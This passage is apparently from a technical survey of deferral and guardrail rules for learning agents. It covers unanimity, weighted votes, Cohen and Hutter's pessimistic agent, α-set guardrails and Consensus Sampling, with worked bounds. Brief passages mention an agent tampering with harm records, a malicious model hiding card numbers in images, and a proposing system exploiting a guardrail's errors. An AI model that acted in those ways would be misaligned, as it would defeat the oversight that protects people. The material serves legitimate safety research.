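The ideal vote errs at most about twice as often as the best single hypothesis, plus a term that shrinks as m grows. Freund and colleagues show that the factor of two is necessary. Suppose all the hypotheses are right on 98% of cases, and slightly more than half are wrong on each of the remaining cases. If these errors are spread evenly among the hypotheses, each one is wrong on about 1% of cases, but the vote is wrong on 2%.

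The vote can also be much more accurate than any single hypothesis. In another of their examples, one hypothesis is wrong on an eighth of all cases and each of the others is wrong on a quarter, but on every case three quarters of the others are right. With enough hypotheses, the vote is always right, while a rule that required them all to agree would always defer.

A longer list of hypotheses makes the learner defer more often rather than make more mistakes. With enough data, the probability of deferral is at most about five times the error rate of the best hypothesis, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

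These bounds are loose. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and a 1% allowance for unstable answers, one of the settings that Freund and colleagues' formulas permit requires one side to outweigh the other by about 60 to 1, or 98.4% of the vote. Even if the best hypothesis made no errors, the bound on mistakes would be over 40%. A useful guarantee at this setting requires far more data.

Unlike the enumeration algorithm's guarantee, this one also requires new cases to come independently from the same distribution as the training examples. The robot trained only when nobody was nearby, so the guarantee does not cover a parcel with a person beside it.

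A large L(x) can also be misleading. It indicates that the learner has enough data to tell which hypothesis is best, but even the best one may be poor. Freund and colleagues imagine a hundred rules, one with an error rate of 10% and the others all above 20%. After a few hundred examples, the best rule probably outweighs all the rest together. The learner then never defers, although the rule it follows is wrong 10% of the time.

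### When the mentor makes mistakes

If the mentor sometimes answers wrongly, the unanimity rule loses its guarantee, and a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true hypothesis. Suppose A is true, so the robot should move all red parcels, but the mentor, asked about a red, heavy parcel, mistakenly says "leave it". A robot following the unanimity rule then deletes A and D. Under both remaining hypotheses, B and C, red, heavy parcels should stay put, so the robot leaves all such parcels and never asks about them again.

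A robot that expects mistakes can recover. Suppose it assumes that 5% of the mentor's answers are wrong. Each answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the hypotheses it supports by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and no answer reduces any hypothesis to zero. For red, heavy parcels:

| Answers so far | Posterior for moving |
|---|---|
| none | 61% |
| "leave it" (a mistake) | 7.6% |
| then "move it" | 61% |
| then "move it" | 96.7% |
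| then "move it" | 99.8% |

After the mistake, neither side has 99% of the posterior, so the robot asks again. Three correct answers later, it moves these parcels without asking.

The plain unanimity rule cannot make good use of this model of the mentor, because if any answer might be wrong, no answer completely refutes a hypothesis. If the mentor had said "move it" ten times in a row, the probability that heavy parcels should stay where they are would be about one in ten trillion, but a robot following the unanimity rule would still ask an eleventh time.

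Recovery depends on the mentor's mistakes being independent. A mentor who misunderstands what the robot is asking about will give the same wrong answer each time. After three such answers, the robot will be confidently wrong and might never ask again, like the robot that requires unanimous agreement.

Balsubramani treats weighted voting as a combination of two ways to relax unanimity. One is to require less agreement. In an algorithm by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, the learner follows the majority of the version space if the minority is small enough, and adjusts that limit after each mistake so that it makes at most k mistakes. With 10,000 hypotheses, allowing a single mistake reduces the maximum number of deferrals from 9,999 to 200. The algorithm still assumes that labels are correct and that the learner finds out the right answer even when it acts without asking.

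The other is to loosen the version space by keeping every hypothesis whose training error is within a set margin of the lowest, and to act only if all of them agree. Freund and colleagues' weights do both, because a hypothesis loses influence gradually as its errors accumulate and a small dissenting group cannot block an answer.

Noisy answers are a strong argument against deleting a hypothesis after one contradiction, but a much weaker one against requiring unanimous agreement. An agent can allow for errors in the data and still require every hypothesis it keeps to approve the action.

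### Posterior disagreement as a trigger for deferral

A neural network does not provide a list of hypotheses and their probabilities. Researchers approximate one by training several networks, or by sampling one network's weights several times from an estimated posterior. They then use the spread of the outputs to decide when the agent should defer.

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared five measures of uncertainty with two models that had learned from labelled examples when to defer. They used about 101,000 images of the eye, some 3% of which showed glaucoma. With three of the measures, the system became more accurate on the remaining images as it deferred more. The best was SWAG, which estimates a distribution over a network's weights from the path they take during training. With MC Dropout, which switches off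 random parts of the network, accuracy fell as the system deferred more. The learned models did worse than the better measures, especially when the researchers added noise to the images.

The threshold was hard to set because most uncertainty estimates were close to zero, and a small change in it sometimes made the system defer every image. For one method, Wundram and Baumgartner would have had to adjust the threshold in the fourth or fifth decimal place. None of the models classified images from a camera outside the training set well enough for a test of deferral to be meaningful.

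The sampling methods in this study used ten samples each. Even if the samples came from the exact posterior, about 90% of such sets would miss a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1%. An agent would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of including it. Small samples can detect an even split like the one over the heavy parcel, but they will usually miss a single disagreeing hypothesis with low probability, like D.

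Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, estimate a robot controller's uncertainty without sampling. The controller turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Their method places a prior over functions of the controller's internal representation and computes how much the functions that fit the training demonstrations still vary at a new observation. This variance is close to zero near a demonstrated situation and close to one far from all of them. In simulated household tasks, the robot handed its most uncertain starting situations to a stronger controller, which stood in for a human. The single-controller measure did about as well as the disagreement between two separately trained controllers and was up to 50 times faster to compute.

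Keller and colleagues point out that the standard benchmark mainly tests whether a measure distinguishes well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. It is a weak test of whether the measure identifies risky situations within a task, because chance variation in the robot's movements hides much of the difference. They therefore also altered the camera images, instructions and robot states. When the stronger controller had trained on the same kinds of alteration, one version of their measure was better than the two controllers' disagreement for choosing which situations to hand over.

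The method works only if the controller's internal representation distinguishes unfamiliar situations from familiar ones. A parcel robot that had never needed to notice people might represent a parcel with a person beside it almost exactly as it would the parcel alone. The variance would then be low, and the robot would move the parcel without asking.

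## Rules between the two: unanimity among plausible hypotheses

The *plausible-set rule* lies between unanimity and a weighted vote. The agent sets aside every hypothesis whose posterior is below some cutoff and acts only if the action is acceptable under all the others. Ten consistent answers about heavy parcels are then enough to decide the question, because they push the contrary hypothesis below the cutoff. Unlike in a weighted vote, a single hypothesis above the cutoff can still block the action.

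The designer has to decide where to set the cutoff for plausibility and what the agent should do when plausible hypotheses disagree. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and their collaborators have worked out several versions of this rule, with proofs.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised reinforcement learner. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward that could follow an action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. The selected world-models form the set M.

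The value V(π, ν) of a policy π in world-model ν is the reward the agent can expect from following π in that world, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in M.

The worst-case value of the chosen policy is the *pessimistic value*, Y.

An agent like this avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At every step it decides whether to defer as follows:

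1. Draw one world-model at random from the posterior, and one model of the mentor from a separate posterior over the policies the mentor might be following.
2. Compute X, the value of acting as that mentor would in that world.
3. Draw a random positive number Z, for example between 0 and 2.
4. Defer if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0. Otherwise, follow the pessimistic policy.

Suppose the parcel robot faces a single decision about a red, light parcel with a person beside it. Leaving the parcel is worth 0.5 under every hypothesis, while moving it is worth 0.9 under A, B and C and 0.1 under D. If D is in the set, the worst case is 0.1 for moving and 0.5 for leaving, so Y is 0.5 and the pessimistic policy is to leave the parcel. Suppose also that the robot is sure the mentor would move it. The robot has a 99% chance of drawing A, B or C, which makes X 0.9, and then a 20% chance of drawing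 a Z below 0.4. It therefore defers about one time in five and otherwise leaves the parcel.

Under the plain unanimity rule, the robot would defer every time. The pessimistic robot has a fallback that is tolerable under every plausible hypothesis, which saves the mentor's time but delays finding out whether D is true. Because of the random test, the robot keeps asking for as long as the mentor might do much better than it would.

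If the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates, then with probability 1 the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter do not bound how long either takes. They point out that bounds on an agent's total losses are impossible in fully general environments, because some contain traps from which no agent can recover.

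The agent can learn to do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let μ be the true world-model and E any event that a sufficiently simple program could recognise from the agent's history and latest action. Let μ_E be a copy of μ with one change: after E happens, every reward is zero forever. The class of world-models has to be rich enough to include this copy. If w(μ_E) is the copy's prior probability, the theorem is:

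probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E).

Cohen and Hutter write w(μ_E) as the prior of μ times a constant that depends on E. The proof runs as follows:

1. M leaves out less than 1 − β of the posterior, so it includes any single world-model with a posterior of at least 1 − β.
2. If μ_E is in M, any policy that begins by causing E has a worst-case value of 0.
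3. If another policy has a worst-case value above 0, the agent prefers that policy. If none does, Y is 0 and the agent defers.
4. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so their relative odds stay the same. An unlucky run of observations could still lower the posterior of both. The probability that the posterior of μ_E ever falls to 1 − β is at most (1 − β) / w(μ_E), by an argument given below for the true theory.

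The designers need not describe E or even know that it is dangerous. For the robot, moving a parcel beside a person is such an event, and hypothesis D resembles μ_E. The robot will not be the first to do it. If the mentor does it and rewards continue, that refutes μ_E and gives the robot a precedent. This works only if real rewards are never zero, and Cohen and Hutter assume that they always exceed some small positive amount.

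The theorem therefore relies on the agent taking an improbable and usually false hypothesis seriously. This can require a β very close to 1. If μ_E has a prior of 1 in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. But this waiting period cannot make μ_E more probable relative to μ. If μ_E starts out a thousand times less probable than μ, its posterior stays below 0.001 even when the agent has ruled out every other hypothesis, and β must still be above 0.99999.

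The theorem also does not distinguish harmful novelties from harmless ones. A β high enough to keep the robot from being the first to move a parcel beside people may also make it wait for the mentor to move the first parcel on the third of March.

### Using the lowest plausible probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops rewards and has the agent imitate its mentor. Each hypothesis is now a policy the mentor might be following, and it assigns a probability to every action. The mentor may act partly at random, so one surprising action need not rule out a policy.

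Their plausible set has a different cutoff. Rank the policies so that their posteriors satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on. Policy n belongs to the set if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

A policy is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all policies ranked above it. A smaller α gives a larger set of plausible policies.

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it, and defers with whatever probability remains. Suppose the set contains two policies, P and Q:

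| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Policy Q | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The imitator defers 30% of the time. If P always chose action 1 and Q always chose action 2, both minimums would be zero and the imitator would always defer. The unanimity rule is thus the special case in which each policy is certain of its choice. Otherwise, the probability of deferring depends on how much the policies disagree.

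If the mentor's true policy is in the set, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the mentor would, so it never takes an action the mentor would never take. An action's total probability can be slightly higher, because the mentor may also choose it when the imitator defers. If P is the true policy, the mentor picks action 2 in 10% of deferrals, so action 2 occurs with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13 rather than 0.1. More generally, if θ is the probability of deferring, an action is at most 1 + θ times as probable as it would be if the mentor always acted.

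Cohen and colleagues prove that deferral becomes rare. If there are |A| possible actions and the mentor's true policy has a prior of w, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum of cubes can be finite only if θ shrinks toward zero, though the imitator may still defer occasionally, forever. The true policy provably always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w for this guarantee to be useful. Such a small α makes the bound on deferral enormous. With two actions, a w of 0.01 and an α of 0.0001, the true policy stays in the set with at least 99% probability, but the bound allows a sum of cubes as high as 5 × 10¹⁵.

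A simulation gave much better results than the bound. An imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three clients of a travel agency by watching an employee who chose four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, partly at random. It considered 531,441 possible policies, including the employee's true policy, as the theory requires, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. At one point, the plausible policies gave a particular recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it deferred about 487 times per run on average, or on roughly 4% of requests, since a client needed a recommendation on about three steps in eight. A client would quit once the recommendations became clearly inconsistent with their tastes, but none did.

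The remaining result concerns events that would be unlikely with the mentor in charge. Let p be the probability that an event occurs within t steps if the mentor makes every decision. Let S be t² times the bound on deferral above, and let K = S/(27p). If the environment reacts in the same way whoever chose the action, the probability that the event occurs with the imitator in charge, while the true policy stays in the set, is at most

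S / (log K − 3 log log(1 + K^(1/3)))³.

This bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms. With the figures above and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1% only if p is less than about 10^−34,000,000. One reason p must be so small is that the factors of 1 + θ multiply from step to step. The theorem shows that an imitator can keep unlikely events unlikely in an environment that never restarts, but it does not give usable estimates of risk.

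Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether anyone can improve it. They also have no general advice on estimating w, and choosing α well requires such an estimate.

### Why the truth stays in the set

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same α-set to check actions that another system proposes. Each hypothesis is a theory of the world under which an action has some probability of causing harm. A guardrail takes the highest of these probabilities among the plausible theories and blocks the action if it exceeds a limit. As long as the true theory is in the set, the real probability of harm cannot be greater than this maximum. The guarantee is:

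if α < δ × (prior of the true theory), the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

To prove this, let p be the current posterior of the true theory and W = 1/p. Suppose that the next observation has finitely many possible values z. Let t(z) be the probability of z under the true theory, and m(z) its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. After the agent observes z, Bayes' rule changes p to p × t(z)/m(z), and so changes W to W × m(z)/t(z). Since z occurs with probability t(z), the expected new value of W is

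sum of t(z) × W × m(z)/t(z) over all z with t(z) > 0 = W × (sum of m(z) over those z) ≤ W.

So W does not increase on average. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the agent gives equal probability to the true theory and to one on which the coin lands heads 90% of the time. W starts at 2. After heads, the posterior of the true theory is 0.5/1.4, or about 36%, and W is 2.8. After tails, the posterior is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, and W is 1.2. Because heads and tails are equally likely, the average of W after one toss is 2, the same as its starting value.

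If a positive quantity W does not increase on average, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this result, known as Ville's inequality, by imagining that W is a share price. Nobody could expect to profit by buying the share at the start. But if the price had more than a 1/k chance of reaching k times its starting value, someone who bought at the start and planned to sell at that point would make money on average.

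With k = 1/δ, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior is always above δ times its prior, and therefore above α. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set, because the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones is at most 1. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the set at every step.

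Like the unanimity rule's guarantee, this one does not require independent observations. δ covers the agent's whole lifetime, whereas the 1% risk that the posterior-weighted rule allows applies to each decision separately. However, each action that passes the guardrail can still have a probability of harm up to the limit, and those probabilities accumulate across actions.

If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the designers accept a δ of 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. The set of plausible theories is always finite, and if α is 0.0005 and the leading theory holds 10% of the posterior, it contains at most about 4,600 theories.

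Bengio and colleagues considered simpler tests. One multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted probability of harm, takes the largest product and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. The result is a valid upper bound on the real probability of harm, but it is often too high to be useful. With the figures above, a theory that has a posterior of 1% and predicts certain harm gives a bound of at least 20, although a probability can't exceed 1. Another test takes the theory with the largest product and uses its predicted probability of harm as the bound. This works once there is enough data, if the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, but the proof doesn't show how to tell when there is enough.

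The set can also protect the process by which people report harm. Suppose that under one theory a label marks actual harm, and under a rival theory it marks whatever the recording system registers as harm. The two theories make the same predictions while the system works, so with a small enough α, both very probably stay in the set until the system first fails. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, a guardrail based on the set can block the first attempt at tampering.

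### Plausible sets and vote shares

The β-set rule is stricter than a vote with threshold β. If every hypothesis in the set approves an action, the approving hypotheses hold more than β of the posterior, so the action also passes the vote. But an action can pass the vote and fail the set test. For example, if one hypothesis with a posterior of 0.06 rejects an action and 94 others with 0.01 each approve it, the vote share is 94%, which passes a 90% threshold. Under the β-set rule, the rejecting hypothesis enters the set first because it is the most probable, followed by the 85 others needed to bring the total above 0.90. The set is therefore not unanimous, and the agent does not act.

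The agent would act if the same 6% were instead split among twelve dissenters with 0.005 each. All of them would rank below the supporters, so 91 supporters would fill the set. The vote share is 94% in both cases.

Agreement within the α-set does not guarantee that any particular share of the posterior supports an action. Suppose that a thousand hypotheses each have a probability of 0.001. An α of 0.01 admits only a hundred of them, chosen arbitrarily because all are tied. If these hundred approve an action and the remaining nine hundred reject it, the agent acts against 90% of the posterior. Bengio and colleagues' condition prevents this by requiring an α below 0.001δ, which admits all thousand. The α-set is safe only if α is small compared with the true hypothesis's prior.

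In the warehouse, A, B, C and D have posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. Only D forbids moving a red, light parcel beside a person. If the robot defers whenever the plausible hypotheses disagree, the cutoffs have these effects:

| Cutoff | Plausible hypotheses | Red, light, person near |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.95 | A, B, C | move |
| β = 0.99 | A, B, C, D | defer |
| α = 0.05 | A, B, C | move |
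| α = 0.005 | A, B, C, D | defer |

At a β of 0.99, the first three hypotheses have a total probability of exactly 0.99, which does not exceed the cutoff, so D enters the set. At any lower β, the robot ignores D. A vote with a threshold of 0.99 or less also lets the robot move the parcel, so the β-set rule offers almost no extra protection in D's case. The rule improves on a vote when the dissenting hypothesis ranks high on the list, but D ranks last.

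The set includes D if α is 0.01 or less. If D is true, error-free answers keep it in the set, but a mistaken answer can lower its posterior, so the designers need a margin. If they treat D's current posterior of 0.01 as its prior and accept a δ of 5%, they need an α below 0.0005. But they won't know they need this margin unless they already consider D a real possibility.

### Consensus Sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a related idea to a small group of generative models without assigning any of them a probability. There are k models, and the user assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Each model must be able to produce an output and to report the probability it gives to any output, including those from other models. The algorithm makes up to R attempts:

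1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output y.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, defer.

In a single attempt, the division in step 3 cancels the probability of drawing y in step 1, so the algorithm returns y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest figures.

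Suppose two safe models each give a dangerous output a probability of 0.001, while a malicious third model always produces it. A model chosen at random would return the dangerous output about a third of the time. With s set to 2, one attempt at Consensus Sampling returns it with probability 0.001, the average of the two smallest probabilities. The malicious model cannot raise this average, however probable it makes the output.

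The general guarantee is that, for any set of unsafe outputs,

probability of an unsafe output ≤ R × (average probability of an unsafe output among the s safest models).

The proof starts from the fact that, for each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is no greater than the average probability assigned by the s safest models. Summing over all unsafe outputs gives the bound for one attempt, and R attempts multiply the risk by at most R. The user does not have to define which outputs are unsafe, just as Cohen and Hutter's designers do not have to define E.

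With s = R = 1, the algorithm behaves exactly like Cohen and colleagues' imitator with those models as its plausible set. Given policies P and Q from the example above, it returns action 1 with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.1, and defers 30% of the time. Allowing a second attempt reduces deferral to 9% and raises the probability of action 2 to 0.13. If s equals k, the algorithm accepts every output, which amounts to choosing a model at random.

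The safety guarantee holds whether or not the safe models resemble one another, but the algorithm is useful only if they do. Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. The algorithm defers with probability (1 − Z)^R. If a majority of the models are safe and their outputs overlap enough, this probability falls exponentially as R grows. But two safe language models may word the same answer differently, so their overlap can be close to zero in long texts. Kalai and colleagues regard this as a central limitation and expect better results with short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

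They tested the algorithm on images that could contain a hidden 20-digit card number. Each of the 30 prompts had two ordinary sources, which used the same image model, and a third that hid the number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It deferred on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. This was an easy test, because the ordinary sources had identical distributions and the third gave every ordinary picture a probability of zero. Z is then almost exactly one half, so the formula predicts deferral rates of about 50% with one attempt and 6% with four. The results are consistent with those rates, given so few prompts. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that the method defers too often to be practical and becomes much less secure when an adversary controls the unsafe models.

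Giving every model one vote removes the need for a prior, but the user still has to justify the assumption that s of the models are safe. Models from separate companies may be trained on similar data and make the same mistake, and Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts can trick many current models in the same way. If all the models are unsafe on some prompt, the guarantee offers no protection.

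### The cost of consulting many hypotheses

A learner that consults many hypotheses has to find them and then run them. In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) objected that consulting N hypotheses would take N times as much computation as using one, in both training and use. He expected N to be very large. At least one of the N hypotheses has to be harmless and predict as well as its harmful rivals, or a run of bad luck could remove it from the set.

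Cohen replied that even finding the single most probable hypothesis requires comparing many. This comparison takes most of the computation, and a consensus rule only has to keep the next most probable hypotheses as well. He also saw no reason why the shortcuts that make one method feasible would not help the other.

Demski accepted the comparison for idealised Bayesian learners but not for neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a single network step by step without comparing a set of hypotheses, so there are no next-best hypotheses to keep. Earlier versions of the same network are a poor substitute because they resemble the final one and are mostly worse. Training many networks from different random starting points would provide more variety, but they might all arrive at the same harmful solution.

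Cohen thought any method capable of producing general intelligence would have to generate diverse hypotheses anyway, so he did not recommend huge numbers of training runs. The remaining task would be to extract the hypotheses from the network, which he linked to the ambiguity identification problem that Taylor and colleagues had described. When Demski asked how anyone could check for agreement among hypotheses inside one network, Cohen had no method. He argued that a theoretical solution was still a good guide to where to look for a practical one, and that a few hours of failed attempts were not enough reason to give up.

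Cohen's reply is convincing for a learner that actually computes a posterior over a list of hypotheses. For neural networks, the difficulty he concedes is the main one, and three years later Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, still treat it as open. They consider the plausible set much harder to approximate than the posterior, because the guardrail has to find the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. They suggest training another network to search for it, but that network would make its own errors, and the system proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

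Consensus Sampling avoids this search because it starts with trained models. With three models and four attempts, it needs at most four outputs and twelve probability calculations. But three models can easily leave out a hypothesis like D, and then they can all agree to move the parcel.

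## How often each rule lets the agent act

Consulting more hypotheses makes the agent less likely to overlook one like D, but each added hypothesis can also give it another reason to ask. The rule determines how quickly the number of questions grows. A short calculation gives the worst case for yes/no decisions with a mentor whose answers are always correct.

### A budget for deferrals and errors

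Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of w, and the agent uses the posterior-weighted rule with a threshold of 1 − ε. On each yes-or-no decision, it follows an answer if the hypotheses giving that answer have at least 1 − ε of the posterior probability, and otherwise it defers. Whenever it learns the right answer, it deletes the hypotheses that gave the wrong one and rescales the rest to sum to 1. This divides the true hypothesis's posterior probability by the share of the posterior that the hypotheses giving the right answer had before the update.

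- If the agent deferred, the right answer held less than 1 − ε, so the truth's posterior grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ε).
- If the agent made an error and somebody corrected it, the right answer held at most ε, so the truth's posterior grows by a factor of at least 1/ε.

The truth's posterior starts at w, never falls, and cannot exceed 1. If the agent defers d times and makes e corrected errors, then

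d × ln(1/(1 − ε)) + e × ln(1/ε) ≤ ln(1/w).

The right-hand side works like a budget. Take 2^20 equally probable hypotheses, about a million, and an ε of 1%. The budget is 13.86, each deferral uses at least 0.01005 of it, and each error uses at least 4.61. The agent therefore defers at most 1,379 times and makes at most three errors. It cannot reach both limits, because one error uses as much of the budget as 458 deferrals:

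| Corrected errors | Most deferrals possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,379 |
| 1 | 921 |
| 2 | 462 |
| 3 | 4 |

Under the unanimity rule, the agent makes no errors, but it may defer 1,048,575 times. A mentor answering one question a minute for eight hours a day would need about three days to answer 1,379 questions and nearly nine years of working days to answer 1,048,575.

The true worst case for the posterior-weighted rule is just under 1,000 deferrals, because the agent can only delete whole hypotheses. Once fewer than 100 remain, a single dissenting hypothesis has more than 1% of the posterior, so the agent needs unanimity from then on. The limits on deferrals and errors depend on the truth's prior, not on the length of the list. If the truth has a prior of one in a thousand, the limits are 687 deferrals and one error, even if the list is infinite.

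An agent allowed three errors can defer less often by changing its limit on the minority after each error than by keeping a fixed threshold of 99%. The algorithm in Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* does this. According to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), it makes at most k errors and at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1)) deferrals. For 2^20 hypotheses and three errors, that is at most 4 × 32 = 128 deferrals.

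The agent can reach this figure by first overruling any minority of up to 2^15 hypotheses, or 1 in 32. Each deferral then deletes more than 2^15 hypotheses, so the agent defers at most 32 times before its first error. That error leaves at most 2^15 hypotheses, and the agent lowers its limit to 2^10. After the second error it lowers the limit to 2^5, and after the third it requires unanimity among the 32 or fewer hypotheses that remain.

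### Errors that nobody corrects

The limit on errors holds only if the agent finds out about them. An uncorrected error leaves every posterior unchanged, so the agent will make the same error next time. In the framework of Li and colleagues, the learner sees the right answer only when it says "I don't know". This is harmless under the unanimity rule, which makes no errors. A posterior-weighted robot with the same limited feedback could keep wrongly moving parcels beside people for years. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that an earlier analysis of the tradeoff between errors and deferrals requires feedback on every round, whether or not the learner deferred.

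Random checks restore a limit on errors, though a weaker one. Suppose the robot also asks about 1% of the decisions it is confident about, chosen at random. If it was about to make an error, the mentor's answer counts as a correction, which can happen at most three times with 2^20 hypotheses. For each error that a check prevents, about 99 go ahead, so the expected number of errors is at most 297. Checking 10% of confident decisions reduces this to 27. But the checks never end, so their number keeps growing with the number of decisions.

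When no hypothesis is perfect, the agent has to ask more often or make more errors. A related problem is label-efficient prediction, in which the learner sees only the answers it requests. For that problem, *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* gives T^(2/3) as the slowest rate at which requests and excess errors can both grow over T rounds. For a million rounds this is 10,000, ignoring a constant factor.

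Designers can rule out errors by setting ε below w. The truth's posterior never falls below w, so an agent that overrules a dissenting mass of at most ε never overrules the truth, and nobody has to correct it. But the agent is then no longer guaranteed to ask fewer questions than under the unanimity rule. With a w of 2^−20 and an ε just below it, the budget allows about 14.5 million deferrals, compared with 1,048,575 under unanimity. If all the hypotheses are equally probable, each holds more than ε, so the agent has to ask whenever any of them dissents. With unequal priors, it may still avoid some questions by overruling hypotheses whose combined posterior is below ε, but this isn't guaranteed.

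This agrees with the earlier result that the dissenting mass an agent should tolerate is the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the KWIK framework as the case in which the loss from an error is infinite and the loss from a deferral is finite. The tolerated mass is then zero.

### Hypotheses that differ in a single situation

An agent that can choose its questions does best to ask about a situation that divides the remaining hypotheses in half. Twenty such questions are enough to find the truth among 2^20 hypotheses, but some lists of hypotheses allow no such question. Take a hypothesis h and, for each of a million situations, add a variant that gives the opposite answer in that situation and agrees with h everywhere else. If h is true, each answer rules out at most one variant. Under the unanimity rule, the agent has to ask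 about every situation the first time it occurs, so it has no coverage until situations start to repeat.

The hypothesis about the third of March was a copy of this kind. Such copies are hard to keep off the list, because a language that can express "h" and "the third of March" can usually also express "h, except on the third of March".

Under the posterior-weighted rule, if h and its copies are equally probable, the hypotheses that disagree in each situation have a total probability of about one in a million, so the agent never asks and makes at most one error. If it meets every situation, it will almost certainly make that error, because every hypothesis except h contains an exception somewhere. A prior that favours h makes the error less likely but does not reduce the number of questions under the unanimity rule.

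Li and colleagues give a more natural list with the same defect. Each hypothesis is a *conjunction*, which approves an action only if certain features are all present, for example "red, light and undamaged". With n features, a learner that must never be wrong may have to defer on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For example, 40 features can be arranged in 20 pairs, which gives 2^20 situations that have exactly one feature from each pair. The conjunction that requires all 20 features of one such situation approves that situation and none of the others. If the mentor keeps answering "no", the learner therefore has to ask about every situation.

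A learner that answers "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 errors, or 41 here. It starts by requiring every feature, and each correction shows that at least one of the features it still requires is unnecessary. It never wrongly says "yes", because it does so only when an action satisfies the strictest remaining conjunction, and any such action satisfies all the others too. So this learner requires unanimity before it acts. The million questions arise from also requiring unanimity before it declines to act. A warehouse robot that left every doubtful parcel on the shelf could avoid those questions, provided that leaving a parcel is harmless and somebody points out the parcels it should have moved.

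### Coverage after a fixed amount of training

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a learner that does all its learning in advance. It receives m correctly labelled examples, drawn at random, and then either classifies each new case from the same distribution or declines to classify it. Their *consistent selective strategy* is the unanimity rule applied to this setting.

Unanimous agreement provably has the highest coverage possible for a strategy that excludes errors with certainty, as Khani and colleagues also point out. A posterior-weighted learner gives up that certainty whenever it classifies a case on which hypotheses disagree, however high its threshold.

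The strategy also has guaranteed coverage if the list is finite. Let N be the number of hypotheses or the number of possible cases, whichever is smaller, and let c be the accepted chance of an unlucky training set. With probability at least 1 − c,

coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/c)) / m.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any group of hypotheses whose members disagree among themselves on at least a share r of all cases. The whole group can survive training only if none of the m examples falls among those cases, since an example there would refute at least one member. The probability of this is at most (1 − r)^m.
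2. There are at most 2^N groups to consider, so the probability that any such group survives is at most 2^N × (1 − r)^m.
3. Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the bound.

With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, coverage is at least 93% with 95% confidence. With 2^20 hypotheses, guaranteeing 90% coverage at the same confidence takes more than seven million examples. A learner that classifies every case with any one consistent hypothesis needs only 169 examples to be right on 90% of cases at that confidence, because its bound depends on ln N, where N is the number of hypotheses, while the coverage bound depends on N.

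A better proof could not close most of that gap. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a bad case from hypotheses that each predict "yes" in one situation and "no" in all others. With 2^20 of these hypotheses and 300,000 examples, there is a distribution for which coverage is at most 56% with probability at least one quarter.

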